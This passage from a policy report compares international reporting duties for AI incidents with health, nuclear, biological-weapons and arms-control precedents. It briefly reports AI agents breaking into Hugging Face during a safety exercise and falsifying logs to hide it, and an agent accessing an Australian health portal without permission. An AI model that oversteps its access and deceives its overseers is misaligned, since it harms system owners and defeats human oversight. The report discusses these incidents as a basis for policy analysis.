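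It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as 27 November and said that preparations were under way within the trade mechanism. A caption in a Chinese opinion article of 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the meeting as set for that month. The presidents discussed AI at the Shenzhen summit, but this was not the technical exchange that Bessent had described. The leaders' next expected opportunity to talk was the G20 summit in Miami in December.

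### What the channel still lacks

The published texts supply none of the four things a working duty to notify needs: a trigger, an office on each side, a deadline, and a way for the government to find out what has happened.

Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what kinds of notification the governments would give each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

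These triggers would require notices in very different cases. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If the platform had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required an immediate notice. Chan's would have required one only if the American government judged the economic harm serious, which it might not have. In that case, it would not have had to send an early warning about agents that falsify logs, even though that behaviour is the alarming part of the incident. A low trigger also has a drawback, since officials who receive a notice for every minor intrusion may stop reading them carefully.

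Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Alerts make most sense for accidents, where the sender wants to show that it did not intend the harm. A government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to report it, so at most the victim could use the channel to ask a question or complain. Bessent has already alleged that Chinese models were behind AI-based attacks. If the two governments use the channel mainly to accuse each other, engineers who have a real accident to report may hesitate to use it.

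The responsible offices are also unnamed. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Bessent led the first dialogue, according to 聯合新聞網, and both run their countries' trade talks. But someone has to be able to answer at night and understand a technical message. Triolo thought the work would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Sisson added that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, which requires a second, faster route. The link to the trade mechanism is also a risk, because a tariff dispute could interrupt contacts about AI just when tension makes an accident more dangerous.

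No published text sets a deadline. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Bessent thought each side should be able to promptly warn the other about its own models. Public statements did not explain what would happen after an alert. The recipient might have to reply, keep the details secret or refrain from retaliating while the sender investigates. Secrecy matters most to the companies whose systems are involved, and Triolo expected the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

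### The first report has to come from a company

Even with all of that in place, the American government could pass on only what it knew. Most incidents begin inside a company's systems, and Triolo said both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments.

The Medicare case, named after Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows why. An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal for health data on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August, but the Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September, twelve weeks after the access.

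If OpenAI first learned of the incident in August, it was unaware of it for at least the first 44 of those 84 days. The government then learned of it 10 to 40 days later, depending on the date of discovery. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have required a notice by 3 September at the latest. A 15-day deadline might have changed nothing, since a report on 10 September would have been on time if OpenAI had discovered the incident on 31 August. Only a duty to monitor agents while they work could have shortened the period before discovery, because both reporting deadlines start at discovery.

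Suppose the portal had been Chinese and the US-China channel had required each government to alert the other within 72 hours of learning of an incident. With the same delays, and if the American government had heard from the company on 10 September, it could have notified Beijing on 13 September, 87 days after the intrusion, and still complied with the rule. In the meantime, Chinese investigators might have found traces of an American agent in a government system and misunderstood what had happened, which the channel is meant to prevent.

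The laws described above would only partly fill this gap. SB 53 requires a report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", which mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Unauthorised access to a health portal would probably not qualify unless the agent had also deceived its developer in this way. The RAISE Act did not yet apply. Under both laws, reports go to a state agency, and California's may, but need not, pass them on to the federal government. The European code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits this case better, but those reports go to the European Commission, which has no general duty to warn Australia or China.

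In the Caixin article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the American and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. These duties could include the monitoring and reporting that governments need in order to notify each other. The two governments could agree on such duties in general terms, but each country would still have to write them into its own law.

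## Are procedural duties easier to revise than fixed limits?

Supporters of starting with procedural duties expect states to revise reporting and assessment duties as they learn more, and fear that a mistaken cap would stay in force for years. But how hard a rule is to change depends at least as much on where it appears in an agreement as on whether it is procedural or substantive. A duty to notify in a treaty's main text can be harder to change than a numerical limit in an annex.

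### Where a rule sits

| Where the rule sits | What it takes to change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Main text of the treaty | Negotiation, then acceptance by each state, often through its parliament | A UNFCCC amendment takes effect once three-quarters of the parties have accepted it, and only for those that have |
| Annex | A decision by the COP, which then binds every party that does not object in time | A change to a UNFCCC annex takes effect six months after the parties receive notice of it |
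| COP decision | Agreement at one meeting, usually by consensus | The UNFCCC's parties settle the format of emissions reports this way |
| Guidance | Work by a secretariat or an expert body | The World Health Organization (WHO) advises governments on which outbreaks to report |

The details of procedural duties tend to be easier to revise than fixed limits, because states let a meeting redesign a reporting form more readily than they let it cap their emissions. The UNFCCC generally restricts its annexes to lists, forms and descriptive material of a "scientific, technical, procedural or administrative character". However, the central procedural duties are usually in a treaty's main text. The Council of Europe's AI convention puts its duty to assess risks there, and an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

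States also leave easy revision procedures unused. Annex I of the UNFCCC, the list of countries with heavier duties, still omits China, which has been the largest emitter since the 2000s. The reporting forms under the Biological Weapons Convention can be revised by a conference decision alone, yet states last revised them in 2011.

### How a list of diseases went out of date

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are WHO's binding rules on the international spread of disease. The 1969 version required governments to notify WHO of cases of six diseases, which Scoop's *UN Health Assembly Approves New Regulations for Public Health Emergencies* (2005) lists as cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, relapsing fever and typhus. This duty was procedural, but the list of diseases that triggered it was as rigid as a fixed limit.

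WHO's members amended these rules in 1973 and 1981, but the list of diseases only got shorter. They removed smallpox after it was eradicated, leaving only cholera, plague and yellow fever. They never added AIDS or Ebola, both first identified after 1969.

In 1995 the members agreed that the Regulations needed a thorough revision, but they took ten years to complete it. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) eventually led them to speed up. It appeared in southern China in November 2002. It was not on the list, so the Regulations did not require China to report it, and WHO received an official report only in February 2003. The epidemic infected more than 8,000 people and killed almost 800. WHO's assembly adopted new Regulations in May 2005, and they took effect in 2007, 38 years after the 1969 version was adopted. Fidler (2005), in *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health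 Security*, ranks them among the most radical changes to international health law since the mid-nineteenth century.

The 2005 version replaced the list with a decision procedure, which Annex 2 sets out as a flow chart. The chart, the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, still names four diseases that governments must always report: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. For any other event of possible international concern, even one with an unknown cause, officials work through four questions:

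1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* requires a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of making its assessment if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. Under this procedure, officials facing an unexplained and deadly pneumonia in 2002 could have answered yes to the first two questions without knowing which virus caused it.

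The procedure can cover a new disease without an amendment, but it leaves governments more room for judgement. A cholera diagnosis is hard to dispute for long, whereas officials who fear losing tourists may decide that an outbreak isn't serious yet. They can also take their time over the assessment, because the 24 hours start only when it is complete. States were still trying to close this gap eighteen years after they adopted the new Regulations. The amendments that WHO (2023) compiled include proposals from India, Russia, the United States and others for a 48-hour limit on the assessment.

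A duty to report AI incidents can be defined narrowly or broadly. If the United States and China agreed to report only unauthorised access to computer systems, the duty would not cover a model that secretly altered its own training. A broader test, such as whether the behaviour was unexpected and could cause harm abroad, would cover that case, but the government applying the test might want to conceal the incident.

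Legally, the Regulations are easy to change. Under WHO's constitution, an amendment binds every member that does not reject it or enter a reservation by a deadline. WHO's members adopted the latest amendments on 1 June 2024, and they entered into force on 19 September 2025. They do not bind the United States, which rejected them in July 2025. Some governments still went through formal steps at home. For example, the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) is part of a request for the EU's Council to authorise member states to accept the amendments.

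The opt-out rule applies to all of the Regulations, including the parts that limit how states may treat travellers and goods, so its speed does not depend on the duty to notify being procedural. The rule was also available during the decades when the old list went out of date. WHO's members could have added AIDS or Ebola at any assembly, but they didn't change the system until an epidemic had exposed its failure.

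### The EU's compute threshold

Most duties for models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP are procedural. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission must amend this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. It does so by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international limits on training, cites this power as an example of the quick revision that regulators need.

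In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, the largest training runs would have grown about 45-fold between December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the Act, and September 2026.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends raising the threshold tenfold, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and reviewing it twice a year. It argues that the threshold should cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the 10²⁵ figure catches too many older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. By its figures, training computation grows four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold in 17 to 20 months, so a single increase would be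 out of date in less than two years.

The threshold might need to go down rather than up, because better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation. Erben and colleagues weigh this against the limited number of models a regulator can examine and the possibility that society learns to cope with once-dangerous abilities. The right direction depends on whether the EU wants to watch the newest models or every model above a certain level of ability. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of how many models would have crossed 10²⁵ FLOP by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000, which made it hard for the regulator to plan.

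Erben and colleagues also considered a threshold that moves automatically, for example one that stays at a tenth of the largest known training run. It would not need a new decision each time it changed. But developers could not plan around it, and the leading laboratories could shift it by choosing when to disclose their largest runs. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer continuous assessment by a dedicated body.

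Politics has complicated the decision. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

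Over roughly the same period, the EU amended the Act itself, which is supposed to be much harder. The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force just over eight months later, on 27 July 2026. It postponed duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The legislature passed this substantive ban as quickly as the delay to other duties, because both were in the same package. The package did not change the compute threshold.

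Technical standards rank below the law but took even longer. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026. The legislature postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were missing, and the approaching start date made action urgent. An old compute threshold creates no similar urgency, because the duties continue to apply to any model that crosses it.

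Changing the threshold's value might not be enough. *Beyond Training* describes four ways to build a very capable model while staying below a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and letting a finished model do more computation each time it answers. The Act's threshold counts only computation used in training. The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks and indicators, but replacing training computation as the basis of the presumption would probably require the legislature to act. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, a safeguard that the old list of diseases lacked.

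### Can limits be made revisable too?

States can also build revision into a substantive limit. Under the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer, the parties can tighten existing limits by a decision that binds all of them, without new ratifications. An AI treaty could similarly place a compute cap in an annex and let the conference of the parties adjust it.

A formula could even change the cap automatically. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as the superintelligence draft estimates, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall at the same rate to hold ability steady. It would reach 10²² FLOP, the draft's reporting threshold, after about 4.2 years. The parties would not have to negotiate each step, but if the estimate were wrong, the error in the cap would grow every year.

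Finke considers the opposite problem of when to loosen a cap. He surveys eight treaties or treaty systems, including START, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the ozone treaties. None has criteria for ending the whole agreement, but all have rules on duration or withdrawal. The ABM Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, had no end date, and the United States left in 2002 under a clause for "extraordinary events". New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear forces, had a fixed term. The parties extended it once, by five years, days before it was due to expire in February 2021. It has since expired.

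Finke sets four tests, in descending order of weight, for a condition that would relax a compute cap. The condition should be accurate, meaning that it is met only when the risks have been dealt with, even if companies try to satisfy its wording alone. It should preserve sovereignty by leaving each state a plausible way out if its view of AI changes. All parties should be able to verify that it has been met. It should also have a good precedent in earlier treaties.

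| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Current AI systems cause no incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| States have created a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations have advanced far enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

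These ratings are Finke's own judgements, but they show the difficulty. A date is easy to check but doesn't measure risk, while progress in safety tracks risk best but has little precedent in treaties. He therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions must address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions in time, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken.

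This plan borrows from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states committed to research on the ozone layer and left the limits for later. Finke reverses the order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. The cap applies from the first day, and the parties agree later on the conditions for loosening it. The deadline is the weak point, because a government that wants the cap to disappear can reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could decide instead of all of them, though states outside that group might then refuse to join.

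### The advantage that remains

Adjustable caps weaken the case for putting procedure first. In the earlier worked example, where correcting a wrong cap took five years, starting with procedure cost less only if limits followed within 4.3 years. When correction took two years, limits had to follow within 1.7.

Procedural duties keep one clear advantage because states can leave the trigger open. A duty to report any unusual and serious event can cover a danger that nobody foresaw. An equally loose limit, such as a ban on "unsafe" systems, would leave developers unsure what they may build and governments arguing over every case. The advantage disappears when the trigger is a list or a number, as in the 1969 Regulations and the EU's presumption.

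States are also more willing to let a meeting or an agency change a procedure than a fixed limit, but a government can use the same freedom to weaken the procedure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. American administrations rewrote the rules for environmental reviews in 2020 and 2024, then withdrew them in 2025.

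## Do states send the reports and notices they promise?

Procedural duties can restrain risky development only if governments send the information they promised. Some send nothing, and others send reports that are late, empty or false. A late report is accurate but arrives after other governments needed it. An empty report contains little or no information, which is correct if the government had nothing to report. A false report can be worse than no report because readers may believe it. Reminders and training can fix lateness, but they won't stop a government from lying.

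No AI agreement has run long enough to show how often states send the reports and notices they promise. But arrangements on biological research, disease, nuclear accidents and weapons have run long enough, some for almost forty years.

### Yearly returns on biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1986 its parties agreed to exchange yearly reports as confidence-building measures. The reports at first covered high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, scientific publications and contacts between researchers. In 1991 the parties added biodefence programmes, national laws, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. Each report covers the previous year and is due by 15 April, and a state with nothing to declare must still send one saying so.

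The parties originally described these measures as "politically binding" but have never agreed on what that means. According to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025), they were still arguing in August 2025 over whether returns are voluntary or governments have some obligation to take part.

In every year before 2021, fewer than half of the parties sent a return, according to *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's secretariat. Participation has grown since. BWPP (2023), a network of campaigners and researchers that follows the treaty, noted that the number of returns in a year reached 100 for the first time in November 2023. The percentages below are based on the number of parties at the time.

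| Year | Returns | Share of parties |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 92 | 50% |
| 2023 | 104 | 56% |
| 2024 | 113 | 60% |
| 2025, up to 12 September | 108 | 57% |

The 2025 figure comes from the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The Unit expected the final count to set another record. Many returns are late. The United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025) reports a statement by Daniel Feakes, the head of the Unit, that 67 states had met the April deadline that year and 35 parties had never sent a return, compared with 39 and 62 in 2020.

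Some of this improvement probably came from the secretariat. Before 2006, the United Nations office that collected the returns had no explicit authority to remind governments or pursue missing returns. It compiled whatever arrived, untranslated, into a document usually longer than 1,000 pages. The parties then created the Unit and told it to send a notice three months before each deadline. Reminders alone achieved little, since the parties' conferences recorded only small increases in 2011 and 2016. The larger rise came after 2020, when the Unit expanded its practical help. Since 2022 it has held 55 training events for officials from 145 parties. The Unit credits its outreach, but it also mentions greater interest among governments, which the pandemic may have encouraged.

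Many missing reports seem to reflect a lack of capacity rather than secrecy. Bhutan told the August 2025 meeting that the main obstacle was resources, not political will, and other delegations agreed. The officials who fill in the forms often have no legal power to make other ministries supply the information. However, the BWC Implementation Support Unit has heard little from non-reporting states about their reasons, so a government that is deliberately withholding information could be mistaken for one that lacks staff.

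Few people read the returns that do arrive. At a workshop in late 2024, the Unit surveyed about 60 of the national officials responsible for them. Of these, 29 percent never looked at other countries' returns, another 30 percent hardly did, and only 7 percent did regularly. The sample was not representative, but these officials know the system better than almost anyone else in their governments. The Unit has no mandate to analyse the returns, and outside researchers can't do so properly because most states share theirs only with other governments. In 2023 only 31 of the 104 returns were public, according to *BWC confidence-building measures*, a 2024 study by Shearer, Potter and colleagues that draws on interviews with 53 experts. Shearer and colleagues judge that the returns have done nothing meaningful to raise confidence that states obey the treaty.

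### The programme that the Soviet returns left out

The Soviet Union sent returns regularly while it ran the largest biological weapons programme in the world. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the ban. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, several of which were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

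In October 1987, when the first returns were due, the Soviet Union produced a list of about twenty laboratories that could handle very dangerous organisms. The timing and contents suggest that this was the Soviet return under the new measures, although the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Move Toward Pact to Ban Chemical Arms* does not connect the two. Four of the laboratories were military, including one in Sverdlovsk, where a 1979 anthrax outbreak had killed many people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, while American officials believed that the military laboratory had released the spores. The list did not include anthrax among the agents at any of the four military sites.

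A false return can still be useful to a reader who can check it against other information. American officials already had satellite pictures of the clean-up and knew where the victims had lived relative to the wind, so they noticed that the return left out anthrax. A government without that information would have seen an ordinary list of laboratories.

The returns did not expose the programme. Western governments learned much more after the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989. According to Leitenberg, American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew it existed and repeatedly denied it. In September 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, a Russian deputy foreign minister said the activities had run from 1946 until March of that year,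 the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

Even after this admission, Russia did not file an honest declaration. Its 1992 declaration was supposed to describe the whole Soviet programme. In 2005 the US government found that it falsely denied the production and stockpiling of weapons, left out some sites and had never been corrected. Another American report, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*, found in 2010 that Russia's declarations still did not show whether the programme had ended. These are a rival government's judgements, but Leitenberg's history supports them on stockpiles.

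By 2005 North Korea had sent only one return, in 1990, which said it had nothing to declare. The US government believed this was false, but a country with no relevant laboratories could honestly have sent the same return. Libya joined the treaty in 1982 and had sent no returns by the time it renounced its weapons programmes in December 2003. It was submitting them by 2019. Libya started reporting after it decided to give up the weapons, and there is no sign that the duty to report led to that decision.

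### Outbreaks and the 24-hour notice

The International Health Regulations set a much shorter deadline of 24 hours. But that period starts when a government finishes its own assessment, so outsiders can rarely tell how late a notice was.

Researchers have therefore measured the longer interval from the start of an outbreak to its discovery or public announcement. Emily Chan and colleagues analysed WHO's public outbreak reports from 1996 to 2009 and found that the timeliness of discovery improved by about 7 percent a year and that of public announcements by about 6 percent. The new Regulations took effect only in 2007, so most of the improvement must have had other causes, such as news and rumours on the internet.

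Two epidemics that began in China show where delays in reporting arise. The old Regulations did not oblige China to report SARS, and Chinese rules treated an infectious outbreak as a state secret until the health ministry announced it. On 10 February 2003, WHO's Beijing office heard of a strange disease that had supposedly killed more than a hundred people in southern China. The next day, the ministry reported 305 cases and five deaths.

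That report was late, and some of the information that followed was false. In early April the health minister said Beijing had only twelve cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that one military hospital alone was treating about sixty. On 20 April the government raised its count for the city from 37 to 339 and removed both the minister and the mayor. Jiang had corrected the record at personal risk, which no reporting duty could have guaranteed.

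The new Regulations were in force when COVID-19 appeared. In 2021 an independent panel led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, reconstructed the first weeks of the outbreak for WHO's members. On 30 December 2019 the health authority in Wuhan sent hospitals urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause, and the notices leaked. WHO learned of the cases on 31 December from the authority's website and from services that scan the news for signs of disease. The Regulations call for an initial reply within 24 hours when WHO requests information. WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and again on 2 January, and China supplied details of 44 cases on 3 January.

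The reply was therefore about a day late, but the information it lacked mattered more than the delay. Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus in the first days of January, but other countries could not start designing tests from the sequence until a team in Shanghai published one on 11 January. Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. If compliance were measured by counting notices, China would have been recorded as responding within three days, even though the information that would have changed other governments' plans came more than a week later.

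The panel blamed WHO and other governments as well as China. It thought WHO could have declared an international emergency about a week before 30 January 2020, when it did. It also called February a lost month, because most governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. A faster notice would not by itself have made them act.

### The penalty for candour

Other countries may punish a government for reporting an outbreak. After Peru reported cholera in 1991, other countries restricted its fish exports and tourists stayed away. By a common estimate, this cost Peru more than $700 million. A 1994 plague outbreak in India led to flight cancellations and trade restrictions, with losses of perhaps $2 billion.

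South Africa is an even clearer example of how reporting can hurt a state, because its conduct was exemplary. Its scientists identified a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and the country told WHO on 24 November 2021. Within days Britain, the European Union and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant was already present in Europe. South Africa's government complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. A country that monitored variants less carefully would have avoided the restrictions for longer.

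The Regulations limit the restrictions that states may impose, and they require governments to give their reasons when they go beyond WHO's advice. Governments have often ignored both rules. As a result, a state that warns others suffers most of the resulting harm, even though the other states get the benefit.

Suppose reporting an event costs a government C in lost trade and travel. If it stays silent, others discover the event with probability p, and it then loses C plus a further D for having hidden it. Reporting costs less on average if C is smaller than p × (C + D), or equivalently if p is greater than C ÷ (C + D).

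With invented figures of 10 for C and 5 for D, a country does better by reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 10 ÷ 15, or about 67 percent. If other states compensate the country or refrain from bans, so that C falls to 2, the threshold drops to about 29 percent. Raising the extra penalty D to 30 while C stays at 10 lowers it to 25 percent. Punishing concealment and rewarding honesty can therefore substitute for each other to some degree, but punishment requires someone to discover the concealment.

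The calculation treats a government as one person, but a local official may gain from a month's delay even when the country as a whole loses.

### Nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which entered into force that October. It requires a state to notify affected countries "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and to give the time, place and nature of the accident.

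The speed of the negotiations supports the claim that states readily agree to procedural duties, at least after a disaster. It is harder to judge how well they comply, because the duty to notify has so rarely applied. It covers accidents whose release of radioactive material crosses or may cross a border and could affect another state's "radiological safety". The clearest case since 1986 is Fukushima in March 2011. Japan informed the IAEA on the first day, but it could hardly have hidden an accident that followed an earthquake already in the news worldwide. States also notify the agency of lesser events, though the Convention does not require it.

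The release of ruthenium-106 in 2017 was a harder test. In late September and early October, monitoring stations across most of Europe detected this radioactive substance, which forms in nuclear fuel. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a cause. More than forty replied, and none reported an event that could explain the readings. Scientists who traced the winds backwards pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak plant. Russia's own weather service had measured unusually high levels nearby, but Rosatom, the state nuclear company, denied that Mayak was the source, and no state has acknowledged the release.

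The amounts of ruthenium that reached the rest of Europe were too small to harm anyone's health. Even if investigators proved where it came from, the responsible state could argue that it had no duty to notify, because the release did not threaten safety abroad. France's radiation safety institute estimated that an accident of this size in France would have required protective measures for people within a few kilometres of the site. A duty to notify that depends on harm to other countries may therefore not apply to a serious accident if the wind carries little of the release abroad.

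The narrower trigger suggested for the US-China channel would also leave out near misses, because it requires serious physical or economic harm.

### The arms register

The United Nations set up its Register of Conventional Arms in 1991, after Iraq had bought enormous quantities of weapons and invaded Kuwait. Each year governments voluntarily report their imports and exports of seven kinds of heavy weapons, including tanks, combat aircraft and warships. Reporting peaked at more than 120 states for 2001 and had fallen to around 50 by the later 2010s.

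Much of the fall came from states that stopped filing nil returns, which report that a state bought and sold nothing. The fall therefore overstates the loss of information, since the large exporters mostly kept reporting. A sale should also appear in two returns, so the exporter's return can reveal a purchase that the importer left out. But once nil returns become rare, a reader can no longer tell whether a government that files no return bought nothing or is withholding what it bought.

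Political disputes have also interrupted reporting. China stopped reporting in the late 1990s to protest American entries for arms sold to Taiwan, and resumed about ten years later. The protest did not concern China's own purchases or sales.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, legally requires its parties to send yearly reports on similar transfers. More than four-fifths of the governments due to report complied for the first year, but the share later fell to around two-thirds. That is better than the Register's record, but the legal duty may not explain the difference, because the treaty's parties chose to join and probably include the states most willing to report.

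The Register's founders hoped that openness would discourage dangerous build-ups of weapons, but it is hard to identify a purchase that a government cancelled for that reason. Governments that buy aircraft to deter their neighbours may even welcome having the purchases made public.

### An exchange that worked for twelve years

The record of data exchange between the United States and Russia under New START was very different. Twice a year, each side gave the other a full account of its missiles, launchers and bombers and their locations. Between these accounts, it sent notices of certain changes, such as a missile leaving the factory or a launcher moving to another base. From February 2011 to early 2023, the two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notices, or almost six a day.

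Neither the United States nor Russia found the contents of its New START notifications embarrassing, since moving a missile for maintenance is ordinary work and reporting it admits no fault. Both had permanent centres staffed around the clock to handle the messages. Each could also check what it received against satellite pictures and, until the pandemic interrupted visits in 2020, against what its inspectors saw.

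Reciprocity gave Russia and the United States a reason to keep exchanging notices, since each wanted the other's, but it also helped end the exchange. On 21 February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, and Russia stopped sending the required data. In response, the United States withheld its half-yearly data that March and stopped most of its notices on 1 June. Both governments said they would respect the treaty's numerical limits, but neither could check this as well as before. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

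Supporters of putting procedure first should be cautious about using this example, because the notices were part of a treaty that capped each side's forces. Each side could use them to check whether the other was keeping to the agreed limit. Without the caps, the same notices would only have described whatever forces the two countries chose to build.

An older agreement is closer to what these supporters propose. Since 1988 it has required Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before test-launching a long-range ballistic missile. It does not limit the number of tests or missiles. Russia said it would keep sending these notices even as it suspended New START. It had its own strong reason to continue, because an unannounced launch could look like the start of an attack.

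### Why states keep some of these duties and neglect others

The five arrangements differ in what a report costs its sender and what the sender gets for it.

| Arrangement | What the sender reveals | What it gets in return | How others might find out anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC returns | Mostly routine facts, unless it has a secret programme | Access to returns that few officials read | Defectors and intelligence agencies |
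| Outbreak notices | An emergency that may lead to travel bans | Sometimes medical help | Doctors, news reports and sick travellers |
| Nuclear accident notices | A failure at one of its own sites | Help if it asks | Radiation monitors in other countries |
| Arms register | Sales and purchases, many of them already public | Returns that it could read without sending its own | The other party to the sale |
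| New START notices | Routine movements of weapons | The same information from its rival | Satellites and inspectors |

Reciprocity worked in New START because each side could stop sending notices if the other did. This threat is weak in an agreement with nearly 190 parties. A state that doesn't submit a BWC report can still read the other states' reports, and few of them would notice that its own was missing. A large treaty needs someone to track which states have reported, so the BWC's secretariat has been more valuable than its small size suggests.

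A secretariat can help governments that are willing to report and embarrass those that are lazy about it, but it could not have made the Soviet Union tell the truth. In the worst cases above, the correction came from a defector, a military surgeon or a filter that had caught radioactive dust. Such sources have to be outside the reporting state's control. In August 2019, for example, two Russian stations in the international network that detects nuclear tests stopped transmitting their radiation data two days after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site.

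Independent sources reduce what a government can expect to gain by lying, because they raise p, the chance of discovery in the calculation above. This effect is strongest when they reveal the event's origin as well as the event itself. The government may still not confess, as the ruthenium case shows.

Like New START, the channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 has only two members, so each could stop reporting if the other did. But its messages would be more like outbreak notices. An American official who told Beijing that an American company's agent had entered a Chinese government system would be giving it evidence for an accusation, and perhaps for a lawsuit against the company. The published texts offer the sender no protection. If the two governments also exchanged routine notices, such as the dates and sizes of large training runs, they would probably send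 those more reliably, though a rival could still learn something from them about a company's plans.

The chance of discovery also varies widely between AI incidents. An agent that breaks into someone else's computers may leave traces that the victim can find and publish. But outsiders may see no sign that a system has secretly changed its own training inside a laboratory, so foreign governments would have only the developer's account, passed on by its government.

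## Can anyone check whether the duties are met?

A government's account of its own AI laboratories is more useful if somebody else can check it. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties keep their obligations. It must establish that the government's account is correct, meaning that what it declared is true, and complete, meaning that it left nothing out. If a government accurately reports three training runs but omits a fourth, its report is correct but incomplete, and inspectors who visit the three data centres it named will find nothing wrong.

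### What inspectors missed in Iraq

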